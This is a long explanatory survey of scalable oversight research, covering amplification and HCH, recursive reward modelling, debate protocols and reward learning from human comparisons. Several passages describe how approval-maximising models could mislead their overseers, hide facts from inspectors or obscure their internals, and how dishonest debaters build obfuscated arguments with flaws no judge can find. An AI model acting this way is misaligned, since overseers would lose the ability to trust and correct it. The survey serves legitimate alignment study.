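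This process generally does not end with the answer that HCH would rate highest, because HCH contains only people, whereas the raters here take advice from models that learned to win approval. For example, a person checking an estimate of how many pineapples are in Denmark might ask how long the fruit keeps. In HCH they would get another person's honest attempt at the question, but in the approval tree they would get the reply that another assisted person would like best.

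Recursive reward modelling gives a tree of the same shape, with reward modelling at each link. M(n) maximises a reward learned from the judgements of a person helped by M(n−1). Hubinger finds it hard to say what even one such link converges to. If rewards depend on whole outcomes, models in different parts of the tree may each optimise for a different final result. They could then compete for control of the tree, making its answers less useful and less safe.

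| Scheme | What a perfectly trained model produces | Where the person's help comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | The answer an assisted person would give | Other assisted people |
| Approval-based amplification | The answer an assisted person would rate highest | Models that maximise such ratings |
| Recursive reward modelling | The behaviour with the highest reward learned from an assisted person | Models that maximise such rewards |

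### Why Hubinger prefers the tree of people

Hubinger's case for imitation is that we can know what is in the tree. Developers choose and instruct the people in HCH, who supply all the effort to find good answers, and anyone can reason about how a person would treat a question. To trust the approval tree, someone would have to predict what very capable models do when they maximise human approval. Hubinger thinks these models could very likely game that approval, since people game one another's approval all the time.

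Suppose one in a million of a model's possible answers would mislead the assisted person into rating it 0.95, while the best honest answer gets 0.9. A perfect maximiser would always give a misleading answer, whereas an imitator would give one only as often as an assisted person would write one, which may be never. In the next round, the person must judge answers with help from the maximiser, which misleads people whenever this scores best. Hubinger adds that the same incentive could lead the model to hide facts from anyone who inspects it, or to make its internal workings harder to read.

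This argument makes approval harder to trust, but it doesn't prove that approval fails. If an assisted person always rates honest answers above misleading ones, the maximiser gives honest answers, the next person gets honest help, and the same reasoning applies in each later round. William Saunders, who posted as William_S, thought that approval-based amplification could be outer aligned too. According to Wei Dai, Saunders still needed to give a fuller argument for why it would not fail. Such an argument would have to show that help makes people harder to fool at least as fast as training makes models better at fooling them.

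Hubinger is similarly undecided about which tree would be more useful, because the approval tree can include good ideas that no person would have had, but also convincing ideas that turn out to be empty. Developers would notice empty ideas that failed quickly, but if the ideas took years to fail, approval training could look better than it is until then.

### Can a tree of people go wrong?

One commenter pointed out that human societies do things no sensible individual would choose, and added that if the argument for HCH already fails for fairly ordinary combinations of people, the full tree could be dangerous in unpredictable ways. Another commenter noted that unrelated mistakes by people in the tree may do little damage, but a shared wrong idea about what humans value can affect a great many branches at once.

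A deliberate attack could spread in the same way. Saunders describes the worry that some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, could turn whoever reads it against the task. That person could then pass the input on. The risk grows with the size of the tree. Ten rounds of the three-subquestion process described earlier amount to the work of 29,524 people. If each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of meeting such an input and giving in, the chance that at least one did would be about 95%.

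Christiano's proposed defence is to let each person read only very short messages and pass longer ones on unread. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸ two-word phrases and 10²⁸ seven-word phrases. With only 10⁸ possible messages, developers could in principle record a person's response to each and replace the person with a table.

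Restricting people to short messages removes most of what makes them useful. Someone who sees two words at a time cannot translate a sentence by feel. Saunders concluded that a model trained this way no longer learns to reason from people, but instead learns explicit rules for reasoning that people must first work out. Christiano was more hopeful after playing three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what a picture shows. They support each claim with simpler ones, from a cat's ears down to lines and angles, until the judge can settle the dispute by checking a single pixel. He believed that the honest side could win quite easily. Hubinger doubted that people restricted to short messages could do very much, and preferred to let them see more and filter out suspicious inputs.

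Restrictions of this kind expose a weakness in the claim that HCH is aligned. Wei Dai pointed out that anyone can make HCH safe by telling the people in it to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so the claim is meaningful only for a tree that can also do useful work. Hubinger accepted this and revised the claim to say that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be misaligned. Such a tree might lack flashes of insight, for example, and it would fail on a problem that needs one if no series of smaller questions leads to it.

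The people in the tree might then turn to brute-force search, which would again select answers for approval. Suppose they have to design a better battery, and nobody knows how to divide the problem. They could go through a vast number of possible designs and return the one that a colleague rates highest. Even though only people are involved, this process may choose a design that merely looks good.

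Hubinger's answer is to instruct people not to do this, a rule Saunders had thought hard to write. Saunders thought imitation would differ from approval only with such a rule, and nobody had written one. He also doubted that imitation alone could discover better ways of dividing problems than people already use. He preferred to use imitation wherever a problem can be solved without search, and approval only where necessary.

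### When the model cannot copy its teacher

The arguments so far assume that M can learn to do whatever Amp(M) does. Christiano's main objection to imitation concerns what happens when M can't. He gives the example of building a tower of blocks. An expert stacks the blocks quickly, and the tower stays up 99% of the time. A clumsier learner that stacks quickly knocks the tower over every time. It could build a stable tower by working slowly, but the expert never works slowly, so the learner has no example to copy.

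The usual imitation loss makes matters worse. Let s be the probability that the learner stacks quickly. It can almost never produce a fast tower that stands, so give that outcome a tiny fixed probability ε, which keeps the loss finite. The expert's other outcome, a fast tower that falls, has probability s for the learner. The loss is then approximately

−0.99 log ε − 0.01 log s

The learner can change only the second term, which is smallest when s = 1. Perfect training therefore produces a learner that always stacks quickly and always fails, because failing quickly is the only thing it can do that the expert also does. If a judge instead gives 1 to a standing tower and 0 to a fallen one, the average reward is 1 − s, and the learner does best by working slowly.

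Amplification makes such a gap likely, because a person with many copies of M is supposed to be more capable than M. In a summary of a September 2019 email discussion with Hubinger, Christiano and Saunders, Wei Dai reported that Christiano saw this as a big problem for imitation. Once the overseer can do things that no model of the available kind could learn, getting as close as possible to HCH is a good goal only if "close" is defined in a sophisticated way. Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. It would make them harder until the model stopped learning, then make them easier again. Christiano had not replied to this.

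He had doubted the capabilities of imitation since at least 2016, when he compared versions of HCH that developers might actually build. A tree built from a prediction algorithm can't be more capable than that algorithm, and he suspected it would be less capable. He thought a tree built from a reinforcement learner maximising human evaluations probably could match the learner's full ability. In a later discussion he said he didn't see how a developer could compete with imitation alone, unless reinforcement learning added nothing.

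Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains a similar change of course. Ought, a non-profit, studied how people can answer hard questions by dividing them up. Until March 2019 its participants divided the task itself, which Ought calls *factored generation* and which corresponds to imitative amplification. They then switched to *factored evaluation*, dividing up the question of which of two answers is better, as in approval-based amplification. Ought gave four reasons:

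- Where experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, people can use those answers without rebuilding them from small steps.
- Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.
- Dividing any interesting task produced enormous trees. Ought could shrink them by letting experts answer for whole branches and letting adversaries choose which branches to check, but that already comes close to evaluation.
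- A model that can't copy a demonstration exactly needs some measure of which departures from it are worse. An evaluation supplies one.

The fourth reason generalises the block tower example. The third turned out to be weaker, because the trees also grew large under factored evaluation. One had 42 subquestions and was still unfinished after more than two months. Saunders also said that factored evaluation makes experiments with people easier to run. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a tool for forecasters, so it never used the approach to train a capable model.

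Approval-based amplification has its own demanding requirement, which Christiano calls *informed oversight*. The overseer needs to know whatever the model knows about how good its answer is. He gives the example of a model that has to draw an original picture and instead alters an existing one. The model needs to know only the picture it copied, but an overseer who wants to rule out copying may have to consider every existing picture. Even an overseer who is more capable than the model in every other way could rate the copy highly.

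### Proposed repairs

An approval scheme can aim for HCH directly. The person first writes an answer, then sees M's answer and rates how close the two are. Hubinger notes that this could make HCH the limit of approval-based amplification, but doubts that it would stop the gaming, because the person still reads M's answer before rating it and may come to see the question differently. If a program measured the distance between the answers instead, M would have nobody to persuade, but the block tower problem would return, since a slow tower is far from the expert's fast one.

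Christiano's repair for imitation is to make the expert easier to copy. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets it out as a game between Hugh, who is a person, and two AI systems, Arthur and Eva:

1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the two results and guesses which is whose. A correct guess earns Eva 1 and costs Arthur 1, and a wrong guess does the reverse.
3. Arthur learns to produce results that Eva mistakes for Hugh's. Hugh must always complete the task, but tries to do so in a way that Eva would mistake for Arthur's.

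In the block-building example, Eva soon learns that fast, stable towers come from Hugh. Hugh therefore slows down, and Arthur can then copy him. No one ever rewards Arthur for a standing tower, or for any other effect on the world. Christiano takes this as a reason to expect fewer carefully engineered disasters. Hugh is also unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise catastrophic actions, she will attribute them to Arthur, who learns to avoid them.

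Arthur can learn only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. Further amplification would have to make up the difference, and Christiano was less sure that it would work here than for approval. Hugh also has to understand Eva's guesses well enough to adapt to them. The game works only if Eva can tell success from failure, so it also fails in the altered picture example, where Arthur has no reason to avoid making a copy if Eva can't recognise one. According to Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a weaker version of the game happens informally, because researchers tend to demonstrate the kinds of task that their systems can learn.

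A third kind of repair limits how hard the model searches for approval. Wei Dai suggested *quantilisation*, in which the model picks at random from, say, the best-rated 1% of the answers a person might write, instead of always giving the highest-rated one. This makes any particular answer at most 100 times as likely as it would be from a person. If people would write the misleading answer one time in a million, the model gives it at most one time in 10,000, whereas a maximiser would give it every time. But if the best honest answer is just as rare, the model hardly ever gives that either, so the protection reduces performance.

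Saunders suggested automatic checks that discard any answer outside a class known to be safe, such as direct quotations from a human-written text. He also hoped that an overseer could examine each answer more carefully as the number of attempts grows, so that the checking always keeps up with the search. He said these ideas still needed working out.

Hubinger suggested combining the schemes by training one model to approximate HCH by imitation, then using it to judge a second model. The second model would still maximise approval, but the judge's advice would come from imitated people rather than from layers of approval-seeking models. Whether this is safe depends on how hard the judge is to fool.

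### Why some researchers prefer short horizons

In myopic training, the only reward for each step is its own immediate rating. Rohin Shah's main argument for it is that a small error in a long-term reward can encourage a disaster, whereas a small error in approval usually cannot. For example, if an agent earns a point for every berry it collects, almost any way of gaining power helps it collect more berries over a long enough horizon. An overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to collect berries would disapprove of that step, and training would discourage it.

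Richard Ngo, who was sceptical of myopic training, replied that the two kinds of signal are interchangeable. Any set of approval ratings can be turned into long-term rewards that favour the same behaviour:

reward for a step = approval of that step − approval of the best next step

In the earlier two-path example, a far-sighted overseer gave the two steps of path one approvals of 0.8 and 0.2, and those of path two 1.3 and 0.9. The formula gives first-step rewards of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4, which are the original immediate rewards. An agent that adds up rewards over both steps takes path two, like a myopic agent trained on the approval.

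Shah accepted the equivalence for perfect signals, but his claim was about the mistakes people make in practice. Ngo doubted that approval would avoid those mistakes. He argued that to train an agent to collect berries well, the overseer has to approve of steps because they lead to more berries, and gaining power is such a step. An overseer who notices an unwanted attempt to gain power could also penalise it with a negative reward.

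Ngo and Shah agreed that they differed on how the overseer would judge steps. Ngo thought that people would have to rate steps by predicting outcomes. Shah expected amplification to make the overseer more capable than the agent, so the overseer could recognise a sensible step in other ways. The safety argument for myopic training therefore depends on how well amplification works. If the overseer can only judge steps by predicting their outcomes, myopic training loses much of its advantage.

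Ngo's example of the drawback is an agent that sends an email. With long-term rewards, the overseer can give the email a reward of 0 and wait for the reply, which shows whether the email was good. With myopic training, the overseer has to rate the email before the reply arrives. Shah suggested rating each step after the episode ends, but Ngo pointed out that this gives up some of the protection. If the agent spends ten steps misleading the overseer into thinking the result is wonderful, the overseer will approve of all ten.

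Having the overseer rate each step before seeing its results has a narrower benefit, whichever side of this dispute is right. Farquhar and colleagues argue that an agent trained this way has no reason to learn a strategy its overseer can't follow, since the strategy earns no extra approval and probably has drawbacks. They think the remaining hacks, which take only a single step, are easier to deal with.

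Imitation is more strictly myopic, because nobody rates the model's answers. But a model that cared about its future losses might still learn to give simpler, less useful answers, since these would make the person consulting it easier to predict. Hubinger therefore wants overseers to check that the model itself thinks myopically, and expects this to be harder for recursive reward modelling, where the reward covers a whole episode. Shah and Ngo agreed that myopic training does not guarantee myopic thinking. An agent may need to think about the distant future to predict a far-sighted overseer's ratings.

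### Before the limit

Hubinger says that imitative amplification reaches HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Each level of the tree also needs its own round of training, as a commenter on paulfchristiano's *Humans consulting HCH* pointed out, so no finite number of rounds reaches HCH. After ten rounds, developers have the tenth approximation, including any errors carried over from the first nine.

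Imitation with finite training can give worse results than the limit. A model that matches Amp(M) on every training question may still answer other questions badly, and it may have learned a goal of its own that happens to produce the right answers in training. The people in HCH don't prevent this, because they are not part of the trained model.

Stopping training early can help approval-based amplification. Training reinforces a misleading answer only if the model writes it. An answer that the model writes one time in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 attempts, so a short training run will probably miss it. Wei Dai was concerned about long runs, in which the model eventually writes the answer, receives a high rating for it and then writes it more often. A model that has learned to write persuasively may also find the answer much sooner than a random search would.

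Cost also makes real training fall short of perfect training. Christiano estimated that if judging an answer costs ten times as much as writing one, developers can afford to judge fewer than a tenth of the answers. A reward model, which makes mistakes of its own, would have to rate the rest.

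## Is judging a result easier than producing it?

Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and the case for feedback depends on this assumption. They count evaluation as easier if it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights. Their example is a research paper, which takes expertise and hard work to write but which peer reviewers routinely assess. Peer review shows that judging a paper takes less work than writing one, but it doesn't show how often the reviewers are right.

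Leike and colleagues make one exception, for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose the publisher asks whether the inquiry found that a minister knew of a danger. If the model replies only "yes", a judge has to answer the question to check the reply. Leike and colleagues argue that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. If the model answers "yes" and cites page 212, the judge can read that page. A "no" is harder to check this way because no single page proves it.

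### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, has a precise version of the assumption. The Hamiltonian cycle problem is to find a round trip through a network of towns that visits every town exactly once. Twenty towns can be arranged in about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking a proposed trip only requires looking at each of its 20 roads.

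The problem belongs to the class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". The class P contains those that a computer can quickly solve. In the analogy, the agent proposes a behaviour x and the user checks whether it passes, written φ(x). Together they solve problems of the form

∃x φ(x): there is an x that passes.

Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, and Leike and colleagues take this as support for their assumption. The support is limited, because even if the classes differ, that would not show which everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. NP also contains only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so the analogy holds only if the user can check results quickly.

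Recursive reward modelling is meant for cases where the user can't. In Leike's earlier example, an assistant names the greatest weakness, y, in a plan x. The user decides whether the plan passes despite that weakness, written φ(x, y), and the assistant wins if it fails. A plan that survives its worst objection would survive all the others, so the first agent now has to solve

∃x ∀y φ(x, y): there is an x such that, for every objection y, x passes.

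A user who could not list all the ways a bridge might collapse may still be able to assess one of them. If an objection y to a design x is too technical for the user, another agent can offer a rebuttal z, which gives ∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z). Each level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Leike and colleagues note that mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with finitely many alternations, and infer that the scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks.

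The analogy comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which describes a debate in which two agents take turns making short statements and a human judges which of them gave the most true, useful information. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Christiano wrote in a comment on Vika's post that he and Irving considered debate and iterated amplification nearly equivalent, in that probably both will work or neither will. Results about debate are therefore relevant to all three schemes.

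In another comment there, Christiano called the analogy loose, because training doesn't find the best answer at each step. With a real assistant, "for every objection" covers only the objections the assistant finds.

### When copying is easier than checking

Judging a result can be harder than producing it. Christiano gives the example of a policy that alters an existing picture instead of drawing an original one. The policy needs only one picture to work from, but the overseer may have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying. An assistant could help by identifying the source, but it would have to search a vast collection for a picture the policy already had. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a fast general way to recover them from the product.

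One remedy is transparency, which means showing the overseer how the policy produced its output. This is simple if the policy opened an image file, but much harder if it memorised the image in its parameters during training.

The policy could also be trained to explain its work and point out similarities to existing pictures. But an honest explanation would lower the picture's rating, and Christiano thought training for both honest explanations and high ratings would need a new approach. A separate critic rewarded for exposing copies has no such conflict, but it lacks information about which picture the policy copied.

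### Flaws that nobody can find

Explanations can also fail because their errors are hard to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

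One example is a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, is itself prime. The honest debater runs a fast test showing that it is not, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably identifying which one, round after round, would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise object that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who says it contains an error but cannot point to it.

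Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, since a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor proves little. They found no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments. To build such an argument, the dishonest debater repeatedly chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. After many rounds, the debater has either reached a true claim they can defend or accumulated enough false assumptions to support a false conclusion.

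Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Rejecting all long arguments would not help, because honest ones are often long too. In the experiments, two honest arguments were still far from complete at about 30 steps and more than 20 steps. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%.

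Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would expose it if it were wrong. It must be either short enough for a single flaw to turn up or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws. In complexity theory terms, debaters who can do only quick computations reach a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins. They therefore fall short of PSPACE and lose most of what the extra levels added.

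They think the problem may also limit amplification. If a person asks copies of M about each step of such an argument, every copy can reasonably reply that the step is probably fine. In recursive reward modelling, the assistant may correctly classify a plan as bad without being able to identify its weakness.

Having an AI write out every step does not always work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI can be far too long for it to write in a form that people can check. Barnes and Christiano point out a similar problem with human experts, whose well-founded confidence may rest on concepts and experience that they could not explain to a layperson in any reasonable time.

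### Protocols that don't require finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job. A *prover* defends an answer, and the opponent, called an *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
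2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the current claim, the prover gains or loses in proportion to the difference, depending on whether it predicted the direction correctly.
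4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into five subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can express this uncertainty by giving each subclaim a probability of 0.8 and the whole claim a probability of 0. The prover picks a subclaim, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.2. If the prover repeats this, the next error is at most 0.04. Since the prover earns reward only by exposing errors in the estimates, it gains very little. In the older form of debate, the opponent would have had to guess which subclaim was false.

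An estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover whose five subclaims are all true. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only arguments that are *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The argument with five necessary subclaims has ρ = 5, because if each subclaim is wrong with probability 0.2, the conclusion can be wrong every time. By contrast, if a claim about a drug depends on what most studies found, and two thirds support it, ρ is about 4 however many studies there are. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Mathematical subclaims depend on every step of their proofs, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for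 them and use debate for the rest.

"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest prover does well if it can find a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer. It also proves that for every dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward low using a limited amount of extra computation. That computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step, so the factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten.

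The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but developers could not use its method to construct one, because the method needs the true answers. They would have to hope that ordinary training finds one. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and requires the estimator to adapt to a prover whose strategy is already fixed. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

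*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that removes two of these limits. One debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes about them. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge.

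For example, Alice might say that 66 of 99 papers support her claim and that a majority is enough. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding one by checking a paper at random. If she had said that only 50 papers support it, one bad paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, without knowing which subclaims are false.

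The chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level, so it is at least (1/ρ)ᵈ over d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and 200 debates have about a 96% chance. The complete tree, with 99 branches at each level, would have 970,299 endpoints. The guarantee on catching lies holds for each question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

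Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask the human judge questions can do fundamentally better, because the number of questions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. A long chain of reasoning in which every step is essential therefore still takes many questions to check, whatever the rules of the debate.

### Whether debaters can learn to win

These theorems assume that the human's answers are correct and show that certain strategies exist, but training still has to find those strategies. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know the judge's standards in advance and learn only from verdicts. The researchers also doubt that AI's advantage over people will be mainly computational. They think an AI that seems to solve NP-hard problems has probably learned something about the cases that arise in practice,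 so they want theories of oversight to focus on learning.

In one example, there is a single question with two possible answers, and the proposer can use either of two arguments. With the first argument, the judge always reaches the true answer, and with the second, the judge adopts whatever answer the responder gives. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only after losing. In a quarter of runs, it starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the responder then agrees with the wrong answer, the judge confirms it in every round.

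A responder trained to minimise its worst-case losses has no reason to behave differently, because some arguments are irrefutable and beat every strategy. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the losses the responder could have avoided. A responder trained this way contradicts the proposer, and the pair makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. Even this objective can fail. In another case they construct, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once.

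Lechner and colleagues also allow the judge to make mistakes. If the debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from k corrupted ones, the total number of mistakes can stay close to k when k is large. These are worst cases built to test the theory, so they don't show how often real training would go wrong.

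### Is a judge easier to learn than a policy?

The assumption can also be about the data a model needs instead of human effort. If judging a result is simpler than producing it, a reward model should need less data than a policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why training a reward model first often works better than fitting the policy directly to the same human comparisons.

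The result is puzzling because a reward model contains no information beyond the comparisons it was trained on. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, both routes lead to the same policy. They also compared the routes on summarisation, using Pythia language models. The direct route was DPO (direct preference optimisation), which makes preferred summaries more probable relative to rejected ones. On the other route, the policy generated 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and the worst. The reward-model route consistently did better, with GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferring its summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often.

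They attribute this to a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that a good judge is simpler to learn than a good policy. For example, a model judging routes through a maze only has to recognise whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a model producing a route has to know which way to turn at every junction. Learning the simple judge first narrows the search to policies that a simple judge would rate highly. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

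If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is no simpler than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They limited summaries to two words. The reward-model route then gained about one percentage point at most.
- They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how far a summary's words match a human-written reference summary in the same order. A judge has to know the reference to apply this score, and a model that knows the reference can simply copy it. The reward-model route gained nothing.

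The two-word case resembles the exception Leike and colleagues make for tasks with few possible outcomes. The ROUGE-L case resembles the publisher's summaries, where the judge also needs to know the inquiry's report.

Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to demonstrations and cite other studies with similar results, but their own experiments only compare two ways of using feedback. The experiments also don't show that the judgements are correct. A reward model can be easy to learn because the people it imitates rely on something simple, such as length.

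### Do errors grow from level to level?

Leike and colleagues give an argument for recursive reward modelling that works like mathematical induction. It assumes that ordinary reward modelling produces aligned agents and that errors stay within bounds. The first agent is trustworthy because people can judge its work unaided. If agent k−1 is trustworthy, a person with its help can judge agent k's work, so training makes agent k trustworthy too. Repeating this step extends the conclusion to every agent in the series.

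An invented example shows what the second condition requires. Suppose 2% of judgements are wrong at the first level. Each later level adds another 2% of its own, plus m times the error rate of the level below:

error at level k = 2% + m × error at level k−1

| Level | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6% | 14% |
| 4 | 3.75% | 8% | 30% |
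| 5 | 3.9% | 10% | 62% |

With m = 0.5, the error rate never exceeds 4%, so the induction works for the statement "at most 4% of judgements are wrong". If m is 1 or more, no fixed limit holds at every level. The induction therefore requires both a low error rate at the first level and an m below 1, meaning that each level must correct some of the errors it receives.

Leike and colleagues suggested using several assistants as one remedy. If three assistants each err independently 2% of the time, a majority of them is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. But if they are copies of one model and all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 2% of the time. It also matters how the verdict depends on the assistants' reports. If one wrong report out of three is enough to make the verdict wrong, m is close to 3 when errors are rare. The stability condition in prover-estimator debate addresses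 the same problem, since ρ limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion.

The 2% that each level adds may not stay constant either. Because of reward hacking, a person may misjudge a trained policy's outputs much more often than they misjudge ordinary outputs in a test.

Hubinger identifies a related weakness in imitative amplification. M may become stronger than its overseer by finding a more efficient way to produce the answers it learns to imitate. The induction may therefore fail at some step, even though the overseer is always at least as strong as those answers. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

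## Experiments where a program stands in for the human

Training can fail even when every judgement the overseer makes is correct. To study this, researchers choose tasks where a program can compute the correct judgement, and use that program, called a *synthetic oracle*, in place of the person. In an Atari game, for example, the program can read the score and prefer whichever of two clips gained more points. The researchers hide the score from the policy and check at the end whether a policy that earned a high learned reward also scored well.

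### Comparisons instead of a score

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train policies for eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward. They also removed the standard robotics tasks' rule that an attempt ends when the robot falls over, because this rule alone gives a policy some information about the goal.

Contractors gave most of the human comparisons. They read one or two sentences about the task and spent three to five seconds on a typical pair, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. One of the researchers gave the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks.

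With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from the oracle, they did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it rewarded any behaviour that usually leads to high reward.

The Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, covering at most about six hours of play. With 3,300 comparisons from the oracle, policies matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Beam Rider and Pong. They approached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert, and improved a great deal on Space Invaders and Breakout without reaching it.

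Unlike the earlier tasks, the backflip had no existing reward function. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a policy for the driving game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made all these comparisons themselves, so the results don't show how well the contractors would have taught the backflip.

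People sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious. To allow for this, the reward model treated 10% of all answers as coin tosses:

P(first preferred) = 0.9 × σ(r(first) − r(second)) + 0.05

The predicted probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so one careless answer adds at most −log 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the loss from one wrong answer has no upper limit.

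Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the reward model to the oracle's exact score for each clip. This worked much worse than using comparisons on the robotics tasks, probably because the scores varied so much in size. Neither method was consistently better on the Atari games.

The oracle had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When it judged only clips from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the objective, and the policy optimized that part in strange ways. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced rallies that repeated the same movements endlessly.

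### Games that comparisons could not teach

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) compared training on demonstrations alone, on comparisons alone, and on both. They used six games from the earlier experiments and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because good play in these three is very hard to find by trial and error.

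In most runs an oracle gave the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. Each policy trained for 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play, and the oracle's comparisons covered about six of those hours.

Policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and did no better on Hero with more comparisons. The oracle's answers were correct, but they gave very little information about how to play, because a policy that explores at random produces similar clips of aimless wandering.

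Demonstrations solved much of this problem. The policy began by imitating an expert game tester, and the tester's games stayed in its training data while it learned from comparisons. In some runs, the researchers also paired clips of the tester with clips that the policy produced after this imitation stage, and automatically marked the tester's as better. This added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500 without any work for the overseer.

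Demonstrations had a large effect in the games where exploration is hard, and also in Q\*bert, where a policy trained with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons outperformed one trained with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

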